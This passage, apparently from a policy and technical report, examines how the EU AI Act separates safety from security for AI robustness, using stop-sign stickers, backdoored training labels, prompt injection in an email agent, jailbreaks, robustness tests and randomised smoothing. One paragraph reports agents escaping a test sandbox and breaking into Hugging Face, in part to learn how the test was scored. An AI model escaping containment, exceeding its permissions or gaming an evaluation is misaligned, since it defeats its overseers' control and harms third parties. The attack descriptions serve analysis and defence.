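Laboratory results are also relevant to security, mostly when a model does badly. Carlini and colleagues think that a model that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic attacks too. A good score is much less informative. The best available defence for a set of handwritten digits had withstood many attempts to break it with small changes, but it failed completely when Gilmer and colleagues tested it with large changes that left every digit readable.

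Jailbreaks are the hardest case to treat as a matter of model quality and safety alone. They are by definition deliberate attempts to get past a restriction, and the people who make them can share what works and try again after each fix. The provider therefore needs security methods, such as adaptive testing and monitoring for new attacks, even if its safety team is in charge.

But security methods alone wouldn't be enough. A chatbot can give dangerous instructions in reply to a plain request, with no attack involved. It can also refuse harmless medical questions, which makes it less useful but no more secure. Only the people who train the model can correct both faults, and they have to do so without undoing its resistance to jailbreaks.

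## Whether an attack can be told from an accident

The AI Act's division between accidents and attacks works only if someone can find out what was intended, or if the people applying it don't need to know. These people include testers who examine a system before release, incident responders who work out why it failed, and regulators who decide whether the provider did enough. Their evidence depends on how the failure happened.

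### Mud and a sticker

Suppose mud covers part of one stop sign and a sticker covers the same part of another, and a classifier mistakes both for speed limit signs. A tester can reproduce either failure by adding a grey patch to a photograph. Because the tester placed the patch, there is no hidden motive to discover, and the test measures only how the classifier responds to a patch of that size in that place.

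The incident responder starts with the car's records, which contain the camera image and the label but nothing about motive. The responder can tell mud from a sticker by visiting the junction. But a fan may have put the sticker there to advertise a band, without ever thinking about driverless cars. The sticker counts as adversarial only if someone put it there to make the system fail.

A single misreading is weak evidence of an attack. Suppose, using invented figures, that attackers placed 100 of the 100,000 stickers on signs, and that an attacker's sticker fools the classifier 60% of the time and an ordinary one 2% of the time. Attackers' stickers then cause 60 misreadings and ordinary stickers cause 1,998, so a given misreading has about a 3% chance of being the result of an attack.

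A pattern of misreadings can be much stronger evidence of an attack than a single one. Suppose stickers from one batch turn up on three signs, in a different position on each, and the classifier misreads all three. If one batch in 1,000 belongs to an attacker and the misreadings are independent, the chance of an attack rises to about 96%. The weak point in this calculation is the one-in-1,000 figure, because nobody has good data on how many stickers come from attackers.

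A vehicle regulator would receive the responder's findings and the maker's test records. It could check whether the maker had tested the classifier on partly covered signs, and how badly the classifier did. The police would have to find out why someone put up a sticker, and they may never identify the person.

### A wrong label in the training data

A scan of a diseased lung may be labeled "healthy" because a tired radiologist clicked the wrong box or because someone wanted to sabotage the model. A tester can ask a second radiologist to check the scan and can retrain the model without it to measure its effect, but neither step shows why the label was wrong.

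A pattern in the wrong labels helps here too, but it can mislead. Suppose 50 diseased scans have a small white square in the corner and all 50 are labeled "healthy". If radiologists mislabel 2% of scans independently of one another, the chance of this is about 1 in 10⁸⁵, so these can't be 50 separate slips. This looks like the backdoor attack described earlier, but a single careless import would produce the same labels if one specialist clinic stamps a square on all its scans and records disease as 0, while every other hospital uses 0 for healthy. The model could then learn to label any scan with a square as healthy, and anyone who discovered this backdoor could use it, even though nobody planted it.

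If the provider logs changes to its data, the log can help the responder tell an attack from an accident. Fifty edits at night from the account of someone on holiday suggest an intruder, whereas one bulk import suggests a mistake. But the log shows which account made a change, not why, and data gathered from public websites often has no such log.

The regulator can partly avoid deciding whether a false label is an attack or an accident. Article 10 of the AI Act requires the training data of high-risk systems to be free of errors to the best extent possible, and a false label is an error in either case. Intent matters only if the regulator also wants to apply the cybersecurity paragraph of Article 15.

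### An instruction in an email

Suppose an AI agent handles an office's email. A manager sends a colleague a confidential report with the line "Please forward this to everyone in accounts". They had agreed by phone that the colleague would remove the salaries first, but the agent forwards the report with the salaries included. An attacker who wanted to expose the salaries could plant the same sentence for the agent to find. A test that feeds the agent the two texts will give the same results for both, and a filter that checks only the wording can't tell them apart.

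Besides the wording, the responder can check who sent the message, whether the text was hidden in white on a white background, and where the information went. These clues can also mislead. A security team's handout might quote a typical prompt injection, including a suspicious address, to warn staff about it. If the agent reads the handout and obeys the quotation, the record looks like an attack, although the author was trying to prevent one. A careful attacker will imitate the way a manager writes, so that the attack looks like an ordinary request.

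A regulator would do better to look at what the agent had permission to do. If it could send confidential attachments without approval, the provider or the employer had chosen to allow that before either email arrived.

*Developing Assurance Cases for Adversarial Robustness and Regulatory Compliance in LLMs* (Bueno Momcilovic, Balta and colleagues, 2024) leaves motive out of its definition of an attack because motive is often ambiguous. It counts any input that may lead to output the developers didn't intend, so the "adversary" can be a harmless user who was curious or made a mistake. This is convenient for engineers, who can then build filters without having to infer intent. But it stretches the word "attack" to cover an ordinary question that the model answers wrongly, since unintended output includes invented facts. Motive also affects which defences work. The first of the paper's five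 layers of protection includes warnings to people who might attack the system unintentionally. A warning may stop them, but it is unlikely to stop a determined attacker.

### Authorised users and AI intruders

The cybersecurity paragraph of Article 15 concerns attempts by "unauthorised third parties", a term that fits jailbreaks badly. Suppose a provider trains its screening software to refuse to rank applicants by age, and a recruiter finds a prompt that gets round the refusal. Her employer bought the software and gave her an account, so she is authorised to use it, and it's hard to call the provider's own customer a third party.

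A lawyer could reply, as with the keywords hidden in a CV, that "unauthorised" describes what she did, not her access. The list of AI-specific attacks in the same paragraph also includes inputs designed to cause a mistake, without specifying who must design them. These arguments address "unauthorised" better than "third parties", unless "third parties" means anyone except the provider. Nolte and colleagues' view that jailbreaks are closer to cybersecurity fits the paragraph's purpose better than its wording.

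If the cybersecurity paragraph doesn't apply to the recruiter, the robustness paragraph might, because it covers faults that arise from a system's interaction with people. Oddly, the software would then have to be "as resilient as possible" to her prompt, but only "resilient" to the same prompt from an intruder who had stolen her password.

Intent is harder still to assign when the intruder is an AI system. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability in an environment meant to be isolated from the internet when its agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. For Hugging Face this was an attack on its servers and private data, and it disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected it with its own agents. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 calls the agents' actions "unintended" and a by-product of their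 attempts to solve the tests, and its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) refers to "dangerous actions that no human directed". In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, conducted for the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' written reasoning. They found that about 700 agents had joined in, mainly to learn how the test was scored, and that the agents realised the activity was out of scope and unethical. Whether the break-in was deliberate therefore depends on whether an agent's purpose counts or only a human's, and Article 15 has no rule about that.

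### Asking what an opponent could do

Designers can avoid most of these difficulties because they work before anything has happened. The threat model they need doesn't depend on why a particular sticker is on a sign. It might state that an opponent can put a sticker of up to a certain size anywhere on a sign, change labels in the training data, or send the agent an email. Resistance to stickers is then a security requirement, even if nobody ever uses one to attack the car.

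The University of York's *Impact of security on safety*, part of its guidance on robots and autonomous systems, takes a similar approach. It sets designers the objective of identifying how security threats could affect a system's safety at every stage of showing that the system is safe. Designers can then remove the hazards they find without first having to catch an attacker.

Article 15 makes more sense when read this way. "Attempts" and "designed to" describe kinds of event a provider must prepare for, and a regulator can check the preparation without proving that an attack happened. A threat model can also list authorised users as possible opponents, so the provider has a reason to test the recruiter's prompt whether or not a court would call her an attacker. But the method depends on how complete the list is, and *Sustaining Security and Safety in ICT* (2022) describes an intelligent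 adversary as someone who can act outside the limits the designers considered.

After an incident, it's less clear that motive can be ignored. In *Safety and security in and through practice*, a thesis on safety and security in Belgium, Glesner reports Leveson's argument that it can. When a chemical plant explodes, the harm is the same whether or not someone meant it to happen, so responders don't need to settle that question to limit the damage.

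That is true of the explosion itself, but the cause affects what is likely to happen next. If mud caused the misreading, the maker can have the sign cleaned and retrain the classifier on muddy signs. If an attacker caused it, someone should keep the sticker as evidence and check the other signs nearby, and the maker should expect a different sticker once the classifier can handle this one. A responder who isn't sure can do both. Checking a few signs unnecessarily takes little effort, so a reasonable suspicion is often enough to act on, even though it wouldn't be enough for a criminal conviction.

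### Two ways to divide safety from security

People would still disagree about some of these cases even if everyone knew the motive, because engineers use more than one rule to separate "safety" from "security". In *The SEMA referential framework*, Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet (2010) compared definitions from power grids, nuclear power generation and telecommunications. They found inconsistencies and overlaps, and traced the differences to two distinctions.

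Malice is one criterion for telling an attack from an accident. *Sustaining Security and Safety in ICT* uses it to distinguish security from safety, which deals with accidents rather than deliberate harm by an intelligent and malicious adversary.

The other way to distinguish safety from security is by the direction of harm. Safety means that a system doesn't harm its environment, including the people in it, and security means that the environment doesn't harm the system. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026) credits this version to Bloomfield and Rushby. The paper proposes clearer Chinese terms for the two concepts, since the everyday word *anquan* can mean either.

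The two rules classify the cases as follows:

| Case | By malice | By direction of harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mud makes a car miss a stop sign | Safety | Security when mud disrupts the classifier, safety when the car endangers people |
| An attacker's sticker does the same | Security | The same as for mud |
| A careless import mislabels training scans | Safety | Security when it damages the model, safety when patients go untreated |
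| A saboteur mislabels them | Security | The same as for the import |
| A manager's email misleads an agent | Safety | Security when the email misdirects the agent, safety when salaries leak |
| An attacker's email does the same | Security | The same as for the manager's email |
| A recruiter jailbreaks screening software | Security | Safety, because the applicants suffer |
| Agents break into Hugging Face, from its side | Security, if the agents' purpose counts | Security |
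| The same break-in, from OpenAI's side | Safety, if only human purposes count | Safety |

Classifying the road sign, training scan and email failures by the direction of harm gives the same result whether the cause was an accident or an attack, so nobody has to establish intent. The Hugging Face break-in can be classified in two ways, depending on whose system is in question rather than on intent. However, the sign, scan and email failures each fall into both categories, because something outside disrupts the model and the system then harms people. The rule therefore classifies the steps of an incident, not the incident as a whole. The result also depends on where the system ends. If the provider's own staff are part of the system, the careless import isn't harm from the environment.

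This helps to explain why EU documents classify jailbreaks differently. Article 15 divides problems mainly by whether someone intends harm. The Code of Practice for general-purpose models divides them more by who or what is harmed. It puts jailbreaks, which endanger other people, under safety, and theft of the model under security.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025) defines safety as preventing unacceptable harm to people, organisations or society, whether by accident or attack, and security as protecting the system and its assets against adversaries. By these definitions, a planted email can cause a security failure and, through it, a safety harm, while the manager's email causes only a safety harm. The company still has to know the motive to decide whether it had a security failure, but it can start dealing with the leaked salaries before it knows.

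### When a company has to report

Companies face the same problem under reporting laws, because they may have to report an incident before they understand what happened. In the EU, Article 73 of the AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, the NIS2 Directive covers organisations in sectors such as energy and transport, and the Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 covers software and connected devices. Article 14 of the Cyber Resilience Act sets two separate triggers for reporting.

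| Law | What triggers a report | Finding of malice needed? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Act, Article 73 | A serious incident, such as a death, serious harm to health or property, or a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights | No |
| NIS2, Article 23 | A significant incident, which causes or could cause severe disruption or financial loss, or considerable damage to others | No, but the first warning must indicate any suspicion of it |
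| Cyber Resilience Act, severe incident | An incident that harms or could harm a product's ability to protect important data or functions, or that lets in malicious code | No, but the first warning must state whether the maker suspects it |
| Cyber Resilience Act, exploited vulnerability | Reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited a weakness in the product without the system owner's permission | Yes |

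Under Article 73, the provider must report once it has established a link between its system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It normally has at most 15 days from learning of the incident, with shorter limits for deaths and for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. If wrong labels in the training data make recruitment software reject women, in breach of equality law, the provider must report this whether the labels came from a mistake or from sabotage.

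Article 73, however, requires actual harm. Bueno Momcilovic and colleagues point out that an incident generally won't become serious if a later safeguard stops the bad output from having any effect. They add that it's unclear whether a regulator could treat a series of such near misses as proof of poor risk management. NIS2 and the severe-incident rule in the Cyber Resilience Act also cover incidents that could have caused harm.

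*Sustaining Security and Safety in ICT* gives the example of a railway whose scheduling system failed, so no trains could run that day. An operator covered by NIS2 would have to send an early warning about such an outage even if it had no reason to suspect an attack.

Only the rule on exploited vulnerabilities requires the maker to find malice, though it doesn't have to identify the attacker or prove the case in court. Weaknesses that researchers find through good-faith testing don't trigger it. For AI, it is unclear who counts as a malicious actor. A thief who uses a planted instruction to copy customer records from an office agent clearly does. A job applicant who hides keywords in her CV might not, nor might another company's AI agent that breaks in without being told to. A maker that treats such a case as an accident may have nothing to report unless the consequences are bad enough to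 make it a severe incident.

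## Whether the same tests can measure resistance to accidents and to attacks

A laboratory can use the same photographs, labels and scoring program to test how a classifier handles rain and how it handles attacks, but it chooses the inputs differently. To test for accidents, the tester samples inputs at random from the conditions the system is likely to meet and counts the failures, while to test for attacks, the tester searches for an input that makes the system fail. One test could replace the other if a good score on one predicted a good score on the other. Researchers have checked whether it does in some detail for image classifiers, and much less for language models.

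### Sampling and searching

Suppose one input in 10,000 makes a system fail. A tester who tries 10,000 inputs at random, independently of one another, finds at least one failure with probability

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10,000 ≈ 63%

If a system fails on 1 in 10,000 inputs, a random sample of 10,000 tests has a 37% chance of finding no failures. It takes about 30,000 tests to raise the chance of finding one to 95%. By the same arithmetic, a tester who runs 10,000 tests without a failure can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. For accidents, this may be all the makers need, as long as the sample resembles the conditions of use.

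An attacker who learns from each try can find a rare failure much faster than random trials would. A bicycle lock with four dials of ten digits has one combination in 10,000 that opens it, and a thief who guesses at random has a 63% chance of opening it within 10,000 guesses. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right digit, the thief can solve one dial at a time and needs at most 40 tries, even though still only one combination in 10,000 opens the lock.

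The toy sign reader from earlier is a more extreme case. The example image had a total of 2, so the answer flips if the total falls by 2. If a tester moves each of the 3,072 numbers up or down by 0.01 at random, the chance that the answer flips is less than 1 in 10²⁸⁰, so a test on a billion noisy copies would almost certainly give a perfect score. An attacker who can see the total but doesn't know the weights can change one number at a time by 0.01, check the total, and keep whichever direction lowers it. The answer flips after about 2,000 tries.

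A low average error therefore puts no limit on the risk from attack. An attacker who finds a failure can also reuse it, so an input that occurs by accident once in 10,000 times can occur every time if the attacker keeps sending it.

### What errors in random noise reveal about attacks

Noise and attacks are connected on real classifiers, though they look unrelated in the toy model. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, worked out how the error rate in random noise relates to the distance of the nearest adversarial example.

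They used Gaussian noise, which adds a random amount to each number in the image, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. They measured the size of a change by its length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the numbers. For a linear model such as the toy sign reader, the noise error rate μ fixes the distance d from the clean image to the nearest error:

d = −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ)

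Here Φ(z) is the probability that a value from a standard bell curve falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. If the model misreads 1% of noisy copies at σ = 0.1, then Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33 and the nearest error is 0.23 away. A typical noisy copy of a 3,072-number image is 5.54 away, about 24 times as far. The distances differ this much because the noise is spread over thousands of directions, while an attacker puts the whole change into the one direction that leads straight to the boundary between two labels.

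Neural networks aren't linear, so Ford and colleagues checked whether the formula still roughly held. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network misread 1% of noisy copies, then searched for the nearest error with a gradient attack. They used CIFAR-10, the set of small photographs, and ImageNet, a much larger collection whose standard test has 1,000 classes. Most results were close to the linear prediction. In one ImageNet example, the formula predicted an error at a distance of 0.246, and the attack found one at 0.189.

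Poor accuracy on noisy images therefore suggests that a network is also vulnerable to attacks. If it misreads even 1% of noisy copies of an image, an attacker can probably find a misread version much closer to the original than those copies are.

A good score in noise is much less informative, because the nearest error can still be close unless the error rate is extremely small. Ford and colleagues calculate that even with heavy noise (σ = 0.6), the error rate would have to be below 10⁻¹⁵ for the nearest error to be more than 5 away. A change of length 5 is almost invisible on an ImageNet photograph. Confirming such a rate by random testing would take about 3,000 trillion tests in a row without a failure.

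### What training against attacks does in bad weather

If noise and attacks are connected, training against one should help with the other. Ford and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with a benchmark of artificial corruptions, each at five levels of severity. They compared an ordinary network with one whose makers had used adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data, and with another trained on noisy images. These are some of the accuracies, averaged over the five levels:

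| Corruption | Ordinary network | Adversarial training | Training on noise (σ = 0.1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Impulse noise | 53.3% | 68.8% | 81.5% |
| Blur, as if through rough glass | 51.1% | 80.2% | 79.6% |
| Snow | 83.3% | 82.6% | 87.3% |
| Fog | 90.4% | 72.7% | 71.5% |
| Low contrast | 92.2% | 77.0% | 58.9% |
| Whole benchmark | 76.3% | 80.9% | 81.2% |

Adversarial training raised accuracy under noise and some kinds of blur, made little difference in snow, and lowered accuracy substantially in fog and low contrast. At the most severe level of low contrast, accuracy fell from 85.7% to 55.3%. Average accuracy still rose by 4.6 points. A maker who looked only at that average would conclude that the network had become better at handling accidents, even though it would do worse in a car that often drives in fog.

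An exception in the same experiments was an adversarially trained network for handwritten digits. It withstood small changes well, but its accuracy on images with scattered specks was 27.5%, against 81.4% for an ordinary network. It seems to have learned to turn each pixel pure black or pure white, which removes small changes but not specks.

Even the file format can affect a test of resistance to accidents. An ImageNet network trained on noisy images classified 57% of very noisy images correctly when the researchers added the noise directly. It classified 10% correctly on the published version of the same benchmark, which stores the noisy images as compressed JPEG files. People can hardly see the difference between the two versions, and nobody chose the compression to fool the network.

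### Artificial changes and new photographs

Fog that a program adds to a photograph is an artificial change, but a classifier in use has to deal with new photographs taken in new places. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) examined whether resistance to artificial changes carries over to such photographs. They tested 204 ImageNet models in 213 conditions. The makers of 86 of the models had taken special steps, such as adversarial training, to make them robust.

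One of the natural conditions was ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs that other researchers collected to reproduce the original ImageNet test. Every ordinary model scored lower on it than on the original. But models that scored higher on the original also scored higher on the new set, so regularly that Taori and colleagues could predict one score from the other.

This matters for measurement, because a model can do better on the new photographs just by being more accurate everywhere. Taori and colleagues therefore subtract the score they would expect:

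effective robustness = accuracy on the new photographs − accuracy expected from the model's score on the original test

Suppose, with invented numbers, that ordinary models scoring 80% on the original test usually score 68% on the new photographs. A model that scores 80% on the original test and 71% on the new photographs then has an effective robustness of 3 points. A model that scores 90% and 76% would have none if ordinary models scoring 90% on the original test also usually get 76% on the new photographs.

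Taori and colleagues then checked whether models with high effective robustness against artificial changes also had it on ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs. The correlation was 0.24 for corruptions such as noise, blur and fog, which means that one score accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. For adversarial attacks it was −0.05, so knowing how well a model withstood attacks would have been almost no help in predicting how it would cope with the new photographs.

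Some results were partial exceptions. Taori and colleagues also used short runs of video frames that look nearly the same to a person, and scored each model on the frame it handled worst. This is close to an attack test, except that the small changes come from the camera. Adversarially trained models did have effective robustness here, on average 6.7 points on one set of videos and 4.9 on another. However, they started from a lower accuracy. On the first set, the adversarially trained versions of one common network were still 8.5 points less accurate on the worst frames than the ordinary version. On a collection of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects, one adversarially trained model did outperform its ordinary counterpart, by 5.7 points.

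Training on larger and more varied data was the only method that helped with several kinds of natural change, and it did not help reliably. In the best case it reduced the drop in accuracy on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 points to 7.5. Another model, trained on 300 times as much data as the standard ones, showed no benefit.

These results fit with those of Ford and colleagues. Adversarial training makes a network less sensitive to small changes in many pixels, and the benefit carries over to accidents that cause similar changes, such as noise or the flicker between video frames. A new photograph of a different dog in a different garden differs from the old one by much more than that. The benefit seems to depend on how closely the accident resembles the attack rather than on a model's general level of robustness.

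### Later evidence from vision-language and language models

Both studies are several years old and tested classifiers trained on a fixed list of labels. Later image models often learn from pictures paired with text. CLIP, the best-known example, matches images with written descriptions and is the visual part of many larger systems.

The newer evidence on CLIP supports the same conclusion. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) compares ordinary CLIP with "robust CLIP", a version trained further to resist adversarial images. It tests both models on natural variation rather than calculated attacks, as they classify images, mark out the objects in them and answer questions about them. Robust CLIP did worse than ordinary CLIP in most cases.

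Language models have to cope with accidents such as careless typing. *Brittlebench* (2026) measures how changes to the wording or layout of a question affect a model's accuracy. Typos and spacing changes lowered the accuracy of even the largest models by several points. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, since superseded, lost about as much as open-weight models, although it coped fairly well with extra text around the question. The results show that strong models still have trouble with accidents, but they don't show whether a model that handles typos well is also hard to attack, because nobody chose these typos to cause a failure.

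A fair comparison would vary only how the tester chooses the change. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) does this by comparing two sets of replacements at the same positions in the same text. An attack picks one set of words or word fragments by following the model's gradients, and the other set is random. Any difference in effect must then come from the choice of replacement, not from how much of the text changed. The paper's premise is that existing tests give little evidence on whether different kinds of disruption work through the same parts of a model. Two changes can alter the output in similar ways while disturbing different components.

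Other surveys also separate accidents from attacks. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) describes robustness as a set of related abilities that may conflict, including resistance to attacks, to unfamiliar topics and styles, and to rephrased prompts. *The Science of Evaluating Foundation Models* (2025) recommends testing resistance to natural changes with the WILDS benchmark, which includes medical images and online comments from different groups of people, and resistance to attacks with collections of adversarial text.

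There is less evidence for language than for images. An older study cited by Taori and colleagues found that resistance to artificial one-word changes carried over only slightly to natural ones, but few other studies have measured this transfer directly. Makers of language models have no good reason to assume that resistance carries over any better in language than in images.

### Why an attack test needs an opponent

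Testers who sample inputs have to say where the inputs come from, for example photographs from 20 cities, in proportion to how much the cars will drive in each. If they search for inputs that cause failures instead, they have to state a threat model, including how many tries the attacker gets.

The number of tries alone can determine whether an attack succeeds. Suppose a prompt injection works against an email agent 1% of the time, and each attempt is independent. An attacker who sends one email has a 1% chance of success, but one who sends 100 has a 63% chance of at least one success. An agent that resists 99% of attempts can therefore still fail against most attackers who send 100 emails.

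An attacker who reads the replies can adapt instead of repeating the same email. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li built a benchmark of 21 scenarios in which one language model attacks another over several rounds and changes its approach after each response. When they counted only the attacker's first turn, the success rate was 0–1%. A test that stopped after that turn couldn't distinguish an agent that would resist for ten rounds from one that would fail in the second.

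The type of attack also matters. Talluri (2026) tested leading CIFAR-10 models against several types of change and reports, in *AUTO-ART*, a 23.5-point gap between average and worst-case robustness. This is one independent researcher's preprint about his own testing tool, so the exact figure needs confirmation. But a gap isn't surprising, because a model that has learned to withstand tiny changes to every pixel may still fail when an attacker moves or rotates the image.

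A defence can also defeat a fixed list of attacks without removing the errors. Suppose the makers of the toy sign reader add a step that rounds each number in the image to the nearest 0.1. For most images, a tiny change to a number now has no effect on the total, so the gradient is zero and an attack that follows gradients fails. But the weights that cause the errors haven't changed. An attacker who knows about the rounding can work out the changes on a copy of the model without that step, then make them just large enough to survive the rounding.

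Ford and colleagues tested several defences of this kind that other researchers had already broken, including rounding and JPEG compression, and found that none improved accuracy on images with random noise. A noise test takes minutes and would have raised doubts before publication. This is a good use of an accident test in security work, although passing it wouldn't have proved the defences were sound.

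Standard sets of attacks help by preventing the weakest tests. According to Talluri, when Croce and Hein applied one such set to more than 50 published defences, they measured lower accuracy than the original papers in all but one case, often by more than 10 points. But a standard set is public, so a later defence can be tuned to it, on purpose or not. Testers can address this with an adaptive attack, which is built for the specific defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues broke most of the recent defences they examined against jailbreaks and prompt injection, although many had looked strong under fixed tests.

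The two kinds of test also have different sources of uncertainty. If a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 rainy photographs right, its true accuracy on such photographs is probably between about 88% and 92%, and testing more photographs would narrow that range. If it gets 400 of 1,000 right under attack, a better attacker might reduce that to 300 or zero. Testing more photographs wouldn't resolve this uncertainty, which comes from how well the test searched for successful attacks. An attack test can therefore prove that a system is weak but not, on its own, that it is strong.

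### A guarantee that ignores the cause

Randomised smoothing gives a result that, within limits, no attacker can reduce. It is also the clearest case of random sampling bounding the risk from attack. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved the version that follows in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019).

Call the original classifier f and the smoothed one g. For an image x, g returns f's most common answer over many copies with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. Let pA be the probability that f gives the most common answer on a noisy copy, and pB the probability that it gives the runner-up. Then g returns the same label for every change to x whose length is below

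R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28. R is therefore 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

The reason it works is that a small change to x moves the whole cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the new cloud overlaps heavily with the old one. Take the case with two labels:

1. On the original cloud, f says "stop" 90% of the time. Nothing else about f is known.
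2. The attacker moves the cloud by a distance d. The worst possible f would have all its errors lying in exactly the direction of the move, behind a flat boundary.
3. For that f, the share of "stop" answers falls to Φ(1.28 − d/σ). If d is 0.3, it falls from 90% to about 75%.
4. "Stop" remains the most common answer while that share is above one half, which is true as long as d is below 1.28 × 0.5, or 0.64.

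This formula is almost the same as Ford and colleagues', which also gives a distance of 0.64 for an error rate of 10% in noise at σ = 0.5. That is the exact distance to the nearest error for a linear model, and the minimum distance to the nearest change of label for any smoothed classifier. Cohen and colleagues made the classifier take a vote, which let them use its failures in random noise to calculate a minimum size for any attack that changes its label.

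The guarantee can be checked by hand on the toy sign reader. Smoothing doesn't change a linear model's answers, and an image's distance to the boundary is its total divided by 5.54, the length of the weights. For the image with a total of 2, the distance is 0.36. The attack that changed every number by 0.01 had a length of 0.55, so it fell outside the guarantee, and it flipped the answer. An image with a total of 3.55 would have a distance of 0.64, so the same attack would fail.

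No one can calculate pA exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it. For each image, they used 100 noisy copies to guess the most common label and another 100,000 to find a lower limit for pA. They set the procedure so that it had at most a 0.1% chance of giving a radius that was too large. It took 110 seconds per ImageNet photograph. Their best results for each radius were:

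| Radius | Right and guaranteed within the radius | Right on unaltered images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

A larger guarantee needs more noise, which makes the photographs harder to recognise. The same type of network without smoothing classifies about 76% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly, so accuracy was around 9 percentage points lower even at the smallest radius in the table.

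### What the radius covers and what it leaves out

The certified label stays the same under any change within the radius, whether the change comes from a faulty sensor, a speck of dust or an attacker with full knowledge of the model. For an image of 3,072 numbers, a radius of 0.64 allows a change of about 0.0115 to every number at once, or roughly 3 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255. It also allows a change of nearly 0.64 to a single number. Because a certificate covers both accidents and attacks, the same one could serve as evidence under both the robustness and cybersecurity paragraphs of Article 15.

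However, many ordinary accidents fall far outside this radius. If a cloud passes over and every number drops by 0.05, the change has a length of 2.77, more than four times the radius, though a person would barely notice. Fog causes an even larger change. Sliding the picture sideways by one pixel can also be a large change by this measure, because it alters the numbers along every edge. An attacker's sticker also falls outside the radius, because it usually changes a few hundred numbers by a lot.

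Gaussian smoothing guarantees the same radius in every direction. Cohen and colleagues proved that it can't guarantee anything beyond that radius in any direction if all anyone knows about f is how often it gives each answer in the noise. Other researchers have tried different kinds of noise to cover regions of other shapes. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes some of that work, along with results on what smoothing can't do.

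The guarantee has other gaps:

- It keeps the label constant, but the label may be wrong. A classifier that mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit can have a certificate for that answer too.
- It applies to one image at a time. The 49% in the table comes from 500 test photographs, and it says little about photographs from a new camera, for which both the accuracy and the radii could be smaller.
- It doesn't protect availability. When the vote is close, g declines to answer, and Cohen and colleagues note that an attacker can force it to do so often, even with changes slightly smaller than the radius.
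- It assumes that the training data and the rest of the system are sound. A backdoor that uses a large white square would lie outside the radius.
- It has no direct meaning for an email. The length of a change makes sense for pixels, but a planted instruction is dangerous because of what it says, not because of how many characters it adds.

A certificate removes the need to search around each image, but testers still have to choose the right images by sampling.

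### Which tests can be shared

Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, split the measurement of robustness into two parts, "robustness of what" and "robustness to what". The first part can be almost entirely the same for accidents and attacks. In both cases, developers have to decide which kind of error matters most and measure how well the system performs in normal conditions. They give the example of a filter that picks out videos suitable for children. It is better for the filter to reject some harmless videos than to let a harmful one through, whether the harmful video arrives by chance or because someone disguised it.

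The part about "to what" depends on the system and where people use it. A hospital's image reader may need to cope with different scanners, patients of different sizes and different doses of radiation. Tamponi and colleagues, following other researchers, note that resistance to attack is crucial for a driverless car but may not matter to an epidemiologist who forecasts the spread of a virus. The epidemiologist could reasonably skip the attack test. The maker of the car needs both, and can use each kind of test for the following:

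| Test | Use for accidents | Use for attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random sample from real conditions | Estimates how often the system fails | Supplies the ordinary error rate for comparison |
| Artificial noise and corruptions | Measures resistance to those corruptions only | A bad score is a warning, a good score proves little |
| Adaptive attack | Finds rare failures, but not how often they happen | Shows how weak the system is against a stated opponent |
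| Randomised smoothing | Covers any small change to a given image | Covers the same changes |

The same certificates can measure resistance to both accidents and attacks. Noise tests can also serve both purposes, as long as the security team treats a good score only as a reason to continue testing. Random samples and adaptive attacks can't replace each other, because a sample can miss a weakness that an attacker would use repeatedly. Finding a successful attack on a hospital's new scanner, meanwhile, doesn't show how many mistakes the scanner will cause each year.

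It makes sense to run the accident tests first because they are cheaper. If a classifier already misreads 5% of slightly noisy signs, its makers know that an attacker will find errors nearby, and they can fix the noise problem before paying a specialist to design an attack. After retraining to fix either problem, though, they have to repeat both the accident and the attack tests. The network that lost 30 points in low contrast had become more resistant to attacks, so a team that reran only the attack test would have approved it.

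## Whether model weaknesses can be handled as software vulnerabilities

Security teams follow a routine for newly found software flaws. Someone reports the flaw, an analyst confirms it, and an authorised body gives it an identifier. Someone then scores its severity, the maker writes a patch, and the details become public. If adversarial robustness is part of cybersecurity, this routine ought to work for model weaknesses too.

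The sign reader in a hypothetical car has two flaws. The first is a coding error in the program that loads images. It sets aside too little memory, so an attacker can take over the computer with an oversized file. The second is that the classifier tends to misread signs with stickers on them.

The routine can already handle the first flaw. In *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020) cite an entry in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue for a similar memory error in TensorFlow, a widely used machine-learning library. They worked at Carnegie Mellon University, whose CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) passes reports of flaws to the companies affected. Their paper is a thought experiment about what would happen if flaws like the second one also received CVE identifiers.

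### Confirming a report

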